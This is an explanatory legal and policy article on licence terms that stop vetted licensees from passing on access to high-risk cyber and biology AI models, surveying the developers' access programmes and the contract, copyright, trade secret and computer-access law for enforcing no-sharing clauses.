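# Licence terms that stop licensees passing on access to dangerous AI capabilities

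## What a conditional-access licence is and what it restricts

Some AI models are now so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, or at advanced biology, that their developers will not sell the full capability to every customer. They offer it to organisations they have checked, under an agreement with conditions attached, called a conditional-access licence. The developer is usually the licensor, and the organisation is the licensee. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all limit onward sharing, which means a licensee letting anyone outside the licence use the access, the capability or the restricted data.

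Suppose a penetration-testing firm (a company that attacks its clients' systems, with their permission, to find weak points) wins approval to use Claude Mythos 5.2, a model that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. One of the firm's clients, a bank, asks to use the model too. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as it stood on 2 December 2026, lets the firm use the model on its own code, products and infrastructure, but not give the bank a login. The firm needs separate approval from Anthropic before it can run the model on the bank's systems, and even then the bank may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. The firm cannot yet offer a tool that lets the bank type its own instructions, because Anthropic is not yet taking applications for such products. To use the model directly, the bank has to apply in its own name.

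OpenAI and Google DeepMind set similar limits. OpenAI lets firms use the reduced safeguards in Daybreak, its cybersecurity suite, only for internal work, and directs those with customer-facing work to a separate partner programme. Google DeepMind's Fairwind Program prohibits partner organisations from sharing, redistributing or selling access to the models.

### What a licensee can pass on

The bank's request could mean four different things, and a licence that blocks one of them may leave another wide open.

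Access credentials are the simplest thing for a firm to hand over. They consist of the organisation ID, the user accounts and the API keys, which are long passwords that programs use to identify themselves to the developer's servers. Those servers treat anyone who uses the firm's key as the firm.

But the firm can pass on the model's capability without sharing its key. It could run a proxy, a server that forwards the bank's requests under the firm's name, or build the model into a product and sell that. OpenAI explicitly prohibits resale, proxying, embedding and downstream access. How much capability the bank gets depends on what it can ask for. A chat window that relays any question passes on nearly all of the capability, while a scanner that takes in code and returns patches passes on far less.

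A copy is more serious, because it works without the licensor. A licensee might copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a restricted dataset. A licensee without the weights can still make a rough copy by distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* treats distillation as a safety risk because whoever gains the abilities can release them without adequate safeguards. It also describes distillation operations that use thousands of fake accounts.

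The results of using the model include patches, security alerts and reports of what a test found. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it, and that the risk is much lower when people receive only specific outputs. This is why the bank may have the test report without having access to the model.

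The argument works well for patches and less well for some other results. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes using the company's GPT-5.6-Cyber model to examine V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. The model found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine to corrupt memory and escape one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI reported them to Google, which issued a fix. Before that fix, a write-up of the flaws could have helped an attacker who had no access to the model. Outputs in bulk can also be used for distillation, which means training another model to imitate the original, so a term that lets licensees share outputs freely can undermine a term that forbids copying.

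### API access, fine-tuning access and weights

How much control the licensor keeps depends on where the model runs. With API access, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company operates. The licensee sends each request to those servers over the internet, so the developer can check the key, screen the content, keep a record or refuse the request. Anthropic supplied an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, this way through its own API and three cloud platforms, as Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* sets out.

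The licence often unlocks the same model that the public uses, with different safeguards. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users get, is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy. OpenAI, however, trains separate cyber models. It reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests in its own test of advanced security work, such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing authentication. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model that OpenAI developed it from, completed 1.5% with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with the lighter ones that OpenAI gives to approved defenders. These figures measure willingness to respond more than skill, but they give a fair idea of what an outsider would gain from a borrowed login.

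With fine-tuning access, the licensee can train the model further on its own examples. In the hosted form, the licensee uploads the examples, the developer's machines produce an adjusted version, and the licensee uses that version through the API. The developer keeps the weights and can shut the adjusted model down, but it is less able to predict how that model will behave, because further training can weaken a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

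If the licensee receives the model's weights as a file, anyone who has that file can copy it without the licensor noticing, and can run the model with enough computing power.

When something goes wrong, a licensor has more control over API access than over a file on someone else's disk. It can end API access by cancelling the key or switching the safeguards back on, and the next request fails. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5, and the company later restored it for a set of US organisations, according to the announcements in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If the licensee has the file, the licensor can demand deletion and sue if the licensee refuses, but it cannot make the copy stop working or be sure that it has found every copy. Even when API access ends, the licensee keeps any reports, exploits and training data it has already extracted.

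### Why developers restrict onward sharing

Licences restrict passing on access mainly because the licensor has vetted only the licensee. When Anthropic approves the testing firm, it has verified the firm's identity, read an account of its work and obtained its assurances about a list of security controls. Google checks an applicant's security history and whether it has operated ethically. The licensor learns nothing from these checks about the bank, the bank's contractor, or anyone the contractor lends a password to. The firm may know the bank well, but it also has a commercial reason to give the bank access.

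Some vetting already covers more than the applicant. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed considerations that can keep an organisation out, among them the risk that someone diverts the capabilities or compels access to them, and who the work is ultimately for. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that primarily serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that capabilities will be passed on or repurposed.

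Sharing access also makes misuse harder to monitor. By default, Anthropic retains data from the programme's participants to look for misuse. If the firm forwarded requests from thirty clients through one account, they would look to Anthropic like one customer's unusually varied use, and Anthropic could suspend only the firm.

The case against the restriction is mostly about scale. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will likely need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Many of them have no security team that could pass a review, so they would benefit only through somebody else's access. Another objection is that someone has to choose who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described a new centre of power in the industry, in which AI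 companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

The protection may not last long either. In the same June post, Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its vetting to prevent all misuse. The restriction therefore gives defenders time and reduces the risk of misuse, but does not eliminate it.

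To address the problem of scale, Anthropic is working with partners to build Mythos 5 into security products whose users receive patches but cannot prompt the model. This lets more people benefit from the model's results without having access to it. That seems to meet much of the objection, though the same few companies still decide which products qualify.

### A no-sharing rule and a ban on harmful uses

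The programmes restrict both what licensees do with a model and whether they share access to it, and a licensee can break one rule without breaking the other. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in every tier, whoever the user is. A testing firm that used its own login to extort a competitor would break that ban without sharing access. If it lent the login to a hospital that wanted to patch its servers, it would break the no-sharing rule without harming anyone.

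Restrictions on sharing access and restrictions on harmful use also require different proof. To show that a licensee shared its access, the licensor has to establish who used it. To show harmful use, it has to establish the user's purpose, which is hard to determine from logs in security work because the same exploit may be part of an authorised test or a criminal attack.

A licensee also needs separate permission from the owner of the system it targets. OpenAI allows approved users to test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, but bars them from extending Daybreak to third-party customers or "customer-facing workflows". The wording leaves unclear whether the testing firm's paid work for the bank is a customer-facing workflow, even though the bank has authorised it. The firm would do well to get an answer from OpenAI in writing. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by distinguishing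 internal use (work on the licensee's own systems) from external use (work for its customers, or inside a product they use) and requiring a second approval for external use.

### From structured access to trusted access programmes

The idea behind these licences comes from a debate about whether developers should publish powerful models at all. *Structured access* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane, proposed a middle course between releasing a model outright and keeping it private. Developers would let people use the model through an interface that limits what they can do with it and prevents them from modifying or copying it. OpenAI's API for its GPT-3 language model, which opened in 2020, was an early commercial example.

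Behavioural-use licences came from people who wanted to release models openly but not for every purpose. Danish Contractor and colleagues argued for them in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022), and the BigScience research collaboration released its BLOOM language model under such a licence the same year. Anyone could download BLOOM and pass it on, provided that they bound the next user to the same list of forbidden uses, a requirement known as a flow-down clause. The clause restricts what people do with the model but not who can use it.

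In a trusted access programme, a developer vets applicants and gives those it approves access that other customers do not get. The programme keeps the model on servers, as Shevlane proposed, and adds an identity check, which the behavioural-use licences lacked. By June 2026, Axios was describing the leading laboratories as converging on selective access for their most cyber-capable models.

### The programmes in late 2026

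Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. In June the company extended it to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. The common factor was how many people an attack could affect, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million. Glasswing members are now moving into the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program, which has had its current three tiers since October.

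OpenAI has changed the names it uses for its access scheme, which matters when reading older contracts. In June 2026 OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* presented the scheme of that name as the governance model for Daybreak. By 21 November OpenAI was calling the programme "Daybreak Access", with two tiers, Blue and Red, that it had introduced in August. It first offered both tiers to approved individuals. Red is now for businesses, with a few exceptions, and the newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

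Google ran a limited pilot for governments and trusted partners, announced in July (Google DeepMind, 2026), and launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September. Four Flynn wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026) that the program had more than 650 partners. Anthropic and OpenAI give no comparable count on the pages for their current cyber programmes.

| Tier or programme | Work it covers | Who may join |
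|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, to test it | Organisations, up to 25 users each, after a review with the US government |
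| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Secure code review, malware analysis, incident response | Organisations, and individuals aged 18 or over |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Approved businesses |
| Google, Fairwind | Defensive work and academic research | Governments, critical infrastructure operators and core technology platforms first |

Applicants must supply more evidence for higher tiers. A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can offer an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without either needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old and two testers with recognised certificates. Security companies that want to put OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products apply to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak'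 security project and reveals new cyber model* names Cloudflare and Cisco as examples.

Less is public about the biology programmes. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had enrolled the first participants in a scheme for life-sciences professionals, which it was setting up with the US government. By 25 November the scheme was called the Life Sciences Verification Program, and researchers could apply to it for access to Mythos-class models with safeguards suited to professional research.

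OpenAI gives life science organisations access to its models by more than one route. It offers its mainline models through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* (version of 27 June 2026) to organisations that can verify their identity and show a research purpose consistent with their institution's mission. Organisations that need its most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for select institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

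## Choosing the legal basis for the restriction

Suppose the testing firm breaks its licence by lending its Mythos login to the bank, and one of the bank's contractors starts using it too. Anthropic has an agreement only with the firm, so whether it can sue the bank or the contractor depends on the body of law it relies on. Contract is the first basis to consider, since every programme works through terms that the licensee accepts. Copyright, trade secret law and the statutes against unauthorised computer access matter mainly because they can apply to people who have not accepted any terms.

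Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that any of these legal bases helps AI developers much. They argue that developers probably own no copyright in their models' weights or outputs. If developers rely on contract terms instead, US copyright law may override those terms, and people who receive an output second-hand never agreed to them. When the article appeared, developers had suspended accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms. The article deals mostly with terms that anyone accepts by opening an account or downloading a model, so only some of it applies to a firm that the developer has vetted.

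### Contract and the people it binds

To win a contract claim, the licensor has to show that the licensee agreed to the restriction and broke it. Agreement is easy to show in most US courts, which treat someone who uses a website as having accepted its terms if the site gave reasonable notice of them. It is harder to show when people use a service without an account. In *Meta Platforms v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that had scraped (copied automatically) public pages from Facebook and Instagram without logging in. No one can use a vetted programme without an account. Someone has accepted the terms on the licensee firm's behalf, and the licensor only has to make sure that this person had the authority to do so.

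Changing the terms late is riskier. The social media company X also sued Bright Data, and only afterwards added a ban on helping others to break its terms. It then amended its complaint to rely on the new wording, but the judge did not take up that theory in the order of 9 May 2024 (*X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, US District Court for the Northern District of California). A licensor that wants to forbid licensees from helping outsiders should have the ban in place before it needs to rely on it.

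The bigger limit is privity, the rule that a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it. Judge Frank Easterbrook gave the standard example in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), where he said that the licence inside a software box would not affect someone who found the disc on the street. The bank's contractor is in much the same position.

Licensors do have an indirect route, a claim for interfering with the contract, against an outsider who knew of the agreement and deliberately brought about the breach. The bank would be exposed to this claim if it had read the firm's terms and pressed for the login anyway, but a contractor who thought the login belonged to the bank would not. English law has a similar claim for inducing a breach of contract, and in *OBG v. Allan* (2007) the House of Lords required the defendant to know that a breach would follow. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties)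 Act 1999 doesn't help licensors here, because it lets outsiders enforce terms made for their benefit but doesn't let the parties impose duties on them.

If the licensor wins, the court can award damages or order the licensee to stop. US judges usually reserve orders to stop for cases where money would not make up for the harm, which is easy to argue when a tool for writing exploits has leaked. Meeker (2024), in *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*, describes a rarer remedy, an order to perform the contract. The non-profit Software Freedom Conservancy sued Vizio under contract law to make it release source code under an open-source licence, and in May 2024 the case was awaiting trial. A licensor could similarly ask the court to order the licensee to delete its copies. English judges are more willing to hold a party to an express promise not to do something,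 so an express promise not to share is especially useful under English law.

### When US copyright law overrides the contract

Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal copyright law can displace ("pre-empt") it in two ways. Under express pre-emption, section 301(a) of the Copyright Act displaces any state-law right equivalent to one that copyright gives, such as the right to control copying. A claim survives if it depends on an extra element that makes it different in kind from a complaint about copying. Under conflict pre-emption, a claim fails if enforcing it would obstruct what Congress meant the Act to achieve.

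A developer can't avoid pre-emption by pointing out that its material has no copyright, because courts have often applied pre-emption to facts and other uncopyrightable material too. Henderson and Lemley think this is right, arguing that Congress deliberately left such material free and that a private contract should not undo that choice.

The federal appeals courts, called circuits, disagree about how far express pre-emption goes. In *ProCD*, Matthew Zeidenberg bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings online, although the licence in the box allowed only non-commercial use. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence, reasoning that a simple contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright, which binds everyone. Many courts have followed the decision.

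In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that copyright law pre-empted a claim for breach of a website's terms of service, because the terms amounted to control over copying. Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe song lyrics, and it accused Google of showing copied transcriptions in its search results. It sued under its terms of service because it did not own the lyrics. Henderson and Lemley see almost the same facts in distillation, where a developer with no copyright in a model's outputs uses its terms to stop others from training on them.

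Conflict pre-emption was a minor doctrine in this area until the *X Corp.* order. X wanted to stop Bright Data from scraping and selling public posts, which X's users own and X only has permission to display. Judge William Alsup found three conflicts with the Copyright Act. X was claiming the users' power to exclude others. It would have charged people for copying that the law may allow as fair use. It would also have restricted copying of material that nobody can own, such as user names and likes. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) described this as a different and broader approach to pre-emption. The copyright scholar Guy Rub welcomed the order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, on Eric Goldman's blog, and pointed out that it also avoids a line of Ninth Circuit cases that refuse to apply express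 pre-emption to contracts.

A later ruling from the same district supports the opposite view. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for scraping its users' posts to train Claude, and Anthropic argued that these were copyright claims, which only a federal court could hear. On 30 March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court, according to Crowell's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). She found that Reddit's ban on commercial scraping created obligations beyond those in copyright law. That is encouraging for licensors, but the ruling decided only which court would hear the case and left the merits open. If Anthropic sued a licensee, the licensee could also cite Anthropic's own pre-emption argument against it.

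The risk that a no-sharing clause will be pre-empted depends on what it forbids. Lending a login copies nothing, so there is little basis for either kind of pre-emption of a ban on it. Judge Alsup made a similar distinction when he called X's interest in its computer systems "clear cut" and treated its interest in the data separately. A ban on republishing outputs, or on training with them, is much closer to a ban on copying. It is more likely to survive if the licensee received the material in confidence. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), the Second Circuit accepted that a breach of a duty of confidence can save a trade secret claim from pre-emption, and Judge Alsup said that claims to protect users' privacy should survive.

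European courts have no equivalent doctrine, and a contract can sometimes restrict more when no intellectual property right applies. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the airline tried to use its website terms to stop a price-comparison site from collecting flight data. The EU's Court of Justice held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right covered the data, the Database Directive didn't limit what the terms could forbid, though national contract law still applied. European legislators have instead made particular terms unenforceable. A contract can't stop a research organisation from mining works it can lawfully access for scientific research, or stop a lawful user of a program from observing and testing how it functions. A licensee accused of distillation might rely on the rule about testing, though it is unsettled whether querying a model through an API counts as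 testing a program.

### Copyright

A copyright owner can sue someone with whom it has no agreement. If Anthropic owned the copyright in a file and the contractor copied it without permission, the contractor would be infringing even if they had never heard of the licence. The remedies are also stronger, and include injunctions, destruction of copies and, for works registered in time, damages that a US court can set without proof of loss.

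A licensor who sues a licensee for copyright infringement has to show more than copying, because the licensee has permission to copy. US courts distinguish a condition, which limits that permission, from a covenant, which is only a promise. Breaking a condition can be infringement, while breaking a covenant is only a breach of contract.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading case on licence conditions. Robert Jacobsen let anyone copy and change his model-railway software "provided that" they kept the credits and marked their changes. A company used his files without doing so, and the Federal Circuit held that "provided that" created conditions he could enforce through copyright.

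In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), by contrast, the Ninth Circuit held that players who broke a licence term did not infringe copyright. Blizzard's terms for the game *World of Warcraft* banned bots, programs that play automatically, and MDY sold one. Players who used it broke their contract, but the court held that a breach infringes copyright only if it has some connection with a right that copyright gives, such as copying or adapting.

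Using "provided that" to make a restriction a condition of the licence is worthwhile but isn't enough on its own. If the licence lets the firm copy the developer's software only while it keeps the copy to itself, a leaked copy can infringe copyright. But making "no shared logins" a condition achieves little, because a contractor who types requests into somebody else's account copies nothing that the developer clearly owns.

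#### Weights and outputs

Henderson and Lemley argue that the licensor probably has no copyright in a model's weights at all. The US Copyright Office requires a human to have formed the expression, but training sets the weights' billions of numbers automatically. The people who run it choose only the data and methods. Weights also work like a method for turning inputs into outputs, and the Copyright Act excludes methods of operation.

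The best argument for copyright in model weights is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote. They also reject the idea that weights are a protected compilation of the training data, which developers mostly collect from other people's websites. A developer could argue that its weights contain memorised copies of its own text, but that would undermine its defence against authors who say that models contain theirs.

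Copyright probably does protect the software that runs the weights, but this is of limited help because someone with the weights can usually run them with other software. US lawyers in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) also think that weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, and bare numbers for a patent. These are predictions about what courts will do, so a licensor can reasonably claim copyright in the weights as a fallback, but the licence should not depend on that claim.

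The developer's rights in outputs are an even weaker basis for the restriction. According to a summary on Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles, *Thaler v. Perlmutter* confirmed that works generated solely by AI have no copyright in the United States. Anyone who contributes enough to a test report for it to be copyrighted usually works for the licensee rather than the developer. Many developers' standard terms also assign the customer whatever rights the developer has in outputs.

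Licensors have a slightly stronger copyright argument under English law. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 protects some computer-generated works that have no human author, and treats whoever made the arrangements for creating them as the author. But the government has consulted on removing that protection, and it is uncertain whether weights are a kind of work the Act protects. IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies* reports that in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court decided that Stability's weights were not infringing copies of Getty's pictures. That decision doesn't settle whether Stability owns copyright in the weights.

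For datasets, the EU and the UK each have a database right that protects substantial investment in collecting or checking data, even if the database involved no creativity. The United States has no such right, and a US company can't normally claim the EU or UK right for a database it made itself.

#### Resale of copies in Europe

European law can also limit the licensor's rights. *UsedSoft v. Oracle* (2012) concerned a company that resold "used" Oracle licences. The Court of Justice held that a developer that supplies a downloaded program permanently, for a fee reflecting the copy's value, can't use copyright to stop the customer from reselling that copy. This applied even though Oracle's terms called the licences non-transferable, provided the first customer made its own copy unusable.

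The American rule is nearly the opposite. In *Vernor v. Autodesk* (2010), the Ninth Circuit treated a ban on transfer as one sign that the customer held only a licence and therefore had no right to resell.

*UsedSoft* is irrelevant to API access, because the licensee never gets a copy. It could matter for a weights file if a court treated the file as a computer program and a permanent licence as a sale. The Court of Justice refused in *Tom Kabinet* (2019) to extend the rule to e-books, so it might not apply to a weights file that isn't classed as a program. A licensor can reduce the risk by granting the licence for a fixed term and requiring deletion at the end. *UsedSoft* remained part of English law after the UK left the EU, though the higher courts can depart from it.

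### Trade secrets

Trade secret law suits model weights better than copyright does because it can protect information that no human wrote. Under the federal definition in Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context*, the information must have independent economic value because it isn't generally known or readily ascertainable, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Weights that a developer keeps on guarded servers, or shares with a few partners under a duty of confidence, fit this definition well.

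A no-sharing clause, a list of permitted users and a duty to report leaks in the licence are all evidence that the licensor took reasonable measures to keep the material secret. But if the licensor knows that licensees pass a dataset around and does nothing, a defendant will cite that as evidence that nobody treated it as secret.

A licensor should also be able to say exactly what the secret is. In *X.AI v. Bonta*, decided on 4 March 2026, xAI tried to block a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The court accepted that datasets could be trade secrets. But the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York reports that xAI lost its request because it argued in general terms and identified no dataset or cleaning method that set it apart from competitors. Marking everything "confidential" may therefore give little protection, and a schedule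 that names the files and explains why they are valuable would be more useful.

The main advantage of trade secret law is that the licensor can sue people other than the licensee. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, someone who acquires, uses or discloses a secret is liable if they knew or had reason to know that it came through a breach of confidence. If the firm copied a weights file to the bank, and the bank could see from the accompanying notice that the file was restricted, the licensor could sue the bank. The licensor probably could not sue an innocent recipient for what they did before learning of the breach, so it should write to everyone who has a copy as soon as it discovers that the file has been passed on. Once the file is on a public website and enough people have downloaded it, it may no longer qualify as a trade secret.

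The court can order a recipient to stop using the secret and award damages based on the owner's loss or the recipient's gain. If the recipient acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages. An injunction may be easier to get than damages. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* describes a Fifth Circuit case in which the owner kept its injunction but lost its damages because it had not separated the secret's value from that of the rest of the business.

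Trade secret law fits capabilities and outputs less well. The public knows roughly what Mythos can do, and a bank with access learns no secret about how it works. A vulnerability report may be confidential, but the secret in it probably belongs to the bank or the software's maker. Distillation (training another model on outputs) is harder to judge because federal law expressly allows reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a product. Henderson and Lemley doubt that training on outputs is reverse engineering in the traditional sense, and report that courts disagree on whether a contract can forbid reverse engineering.

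The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has a similar definition and also covers a recipient who knew or ought to have known. It is clearer about contracts, because it permits reverse engineering only by someone under no valid duty to limit it. The UK adopted similar rules in 2018, and English courts also apply their older law of confidence.

### Unauthorised access to computers

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a criminal statute that also allows civil claims, covers outsiders who use a licensor's computers through a borrowed login. The licensor has to show that someone intentionally used a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorisation, and usually that this caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The licensor can then claim compensation and an injunction, whether or not the user agreed to its terms.

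The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his valid login entitled him to use that part of the system, even though his purpose was forbidden. So a tester at the firm who uses Mythos for a forbidden job breaches the licence but does not violate the CFAA. The Court left open whether a contract can limit authorised access, or only a technical barrier can.

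*Van Buren* offers much less guidance on a person who had no login of their own, for whom *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) remains the closest case. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and Facebook users gave it access to theirs. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power Ventures switched to new ones and carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures acted without authorisation once it received the letter. Before that, it could reasonably have thought that the users' consent was enough. A breach of Facebook's terms alone would not have made it liable.

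The same court also decided *United States v. Nosal* that year. David Nosal had left an executive search firm, which withdrew his access. Former colleagues working with him then used a current employee's password to get into the firm's database. The court held that this was access without authorisation, even though the employee had agreed to let them use the password.

Under these cases, the bank's first few sessions may not violate the Act if it honestly believed that the firm could add users. If Anthropic writes to the bank and withdraws any permission, the next session probably will violate it, even if the firm still consents. A licensor that discovers a shared login should therefore notify the outsider as well as the licensee. Anyone the licensor has already turned down is easier to pursue, because they knew from the start that they had no permission.

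The second *X Corp.* order, of 26 November 2024, shows how much notice can matter. The US District Court for the Northern District of California let X revive its claims about access after X alleged that Bright Data had used fake accounts and kept accessing the platform after X withdrew permission. The judge also allowed a CFAA claim, but the ruling on that claim is weak authority because Bright Data did not oppose it at that stage. X's claim for trespass to its servers depended on the harm it alleged, including the cost of 10–20% more server capacity, which is far more harm than one borrowed login would cause.

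Computer-access law has clear gaps. If the firm's own staff run the bank's questions and pass on the answers, only an authorised user has accessed the system. A proxy that forwards the bank's requests through the firm's key is an intermediate case. Once weights are on the licensee's own machines, using them involves no access to the licensor's computers. Henderson and Lemley think it is a stretch to treat clever prompts that get around a model's refusals as hacking.

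In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime but creates no civil claim for the system's owner. EU countries must also criminalise serious cases of access without right, at least where the intruder gets past a security measure. A European licensor that wants compensation will usually have to rely on contract or trade secret law.

### Vetted licences and mass-market terms

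Henderson and Lemley's doubts about whether users accept AI terms are mostly resolved when a licensee has applied, passed a review and accepted the conditions. Their pre-emption argument is also weaker here. Judge Alsup objected to standard terms that changed the rights of hundreds of millions of people, and said he was not concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". Henderson and Lemley suggest that courts might limit the *ProCD* rule to traditional signed contracts, which would still protect many vetted licences.

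There are two reasons for caution. The first is that a small testing firm that applies through a web form probably takes the terms as they are, whereas a government or a large bank may negotiate its licence. A court might still put the firm's licence in the category less likely to be pre-empted, because a programme with a few hundred members doesn't affect the rights of anyone outside it. The other reason is that the Second Circuit has not clearly made this distinction. In *Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems Engineering* (2019), it found a contract claim pre-empted in a dispute between an equipment maker and its business customer. Choosing the court in which the parties must sue might solve this problem, but choosing the law of a more favourable state won't, since pre-emption is federal law.

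The risk under competition law depends more on what a clause restricts than on the vetting of licensees. Henderson and Lemley report that US courts are warier of a company that deals only with those who promise not to compete than of one that simply refuses to deal. A ban on sharing logins with unvetted people has an obvious safety purpose and doesn't stop anyone from building a rival product. A ban on distillation also has a safety purpose, because it prevents dangerous copies, but it protects the developer from competitors too. A licensor would do well to put the two bans in separate clauses, so that if a court strikes down one, the other isn't endangered.

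They also suggest that developers hesitate to sue because they scrape websites themselves, and a win could strengthen the claims against them. Anthropic's position in the Reddit case makes that quite plausible. A claim about a shared login avoids most of this difficulty because the developer doesn't have to argue that it controls the copying of text.

Vetting doesn't resolve the other two parts of their argument, because it can't create copyright in weights or outputs, and it can't make the licence bind a stranger. The second problem is arguably worse here than in the mass market, since the whole purpose of this licence is to keep unvetted strangers out. Trade secret law can apply to a stranger who has reason to know where the file came from. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* underrates this protection when it treats contract drafting as the last real defence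 for weights.

A sensible licence therefore uses contract to govern the licensee's own conduct, confidentiality to protect weights and datasets, and named accounts with written notice to control logins. It can also reserve any copyright that exists, without relying on it. The table compares these four legal bases under US law.

| Legal basis | Credential | Capability, through a proxy or product | Weights | Restricted data | Output | Outsider who never agreed |
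|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Strong | Strong | Strong, some pre-emption risk | Strong, some pre-emption risk | Usable, highest pre-emption risk | Only for knowingly causing the breach |
| Copyright | No | Rarely | Doubtful | Only original text or selection | Very little | Yes, even without knowledge |
| Trade secret | Weak | Weak | Strong while secret | Strong while secret, if the owner can identify what is valuable | Only for the licensor's own secrets | Yes, if they knew or had reason to know |
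| Computer access | Strong after notice | Uncertain | Only for a break-in to the licensor's systems | Only for a break-in to the licensor's systems | No | Yes, most clearly after notice |

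## Writing the clause: who may use the access and what may not be passed on

A firm that lends its login to a client is more likely to argue that the client's analyst counted as its own personnel, or that it sold a service and not access, than to deny that it accepted the licence. Those arguments depend on a few definitions, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum is a good example of them. Its full English text appears in the Albanian version of the application form, OpenAI's *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, as it stood on 9 August 2026.

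The addendum has six sections, plus three paragraphs for government work. It supplements the Services Agreement, OpenAI's standard contract for business customers, so a licensee must read the two together. The 1 May 2025 version of the agreement shows how they fit, but *OpenAI Business Terms*, in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms, lists a newer version dated 1 January 2026. A firm that has signed its own enterprise agreement with OpenAI, or that reaches the models through Amazon's Bedrock service, has a different base contract and should check that instead.

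### Who counts as the licensee

The licensee under the addendum is the entity named in the application form. It may use the programme only "to enable its own personnel to engage in Approved Use Cases", and only for personnel who have a valid need. The testing firm's accountant counts as personnel but has no need for an exploit-writing model, so the firm may not give her a login.

The addendum doesn't define "personnel". Employees plainly qualify, and a freelance tester who works under the firm's managers probably does too. An outsourced security company with its own staff and managers probably doesn't, though a firm that wanted to use one could argue that it does. The nearest term in the Services Agreement, "End User", covers employees, consultants, customers, students and anyone else the customer authorises, but a court is unlikely to read "its own personnel" that broadly. A one-line definition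 in the addendum would remove the ambiguity.

#### Contractors

A licensor can exclude contractors, admit them under a flow-down clause, or approve them one by one. The Services Agreement uses a flow-down clause for confidential information. Each party may disclose it to affiliates, employees, contractors and agents who need to know it and have accepted confidentiality duties at least as strict as those in the agreement.

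A flow-down clause works for a price list but less well for a restricted model, because it binds contractors without anyone having vetted them. Excluding contractors is also a poor choice, since many security teams depend on freelancers. A sensible middle position is to admit individual contractors whom the licensor has approved by name and who work under the licensee's direction, and to require contracting companies to apply separately.

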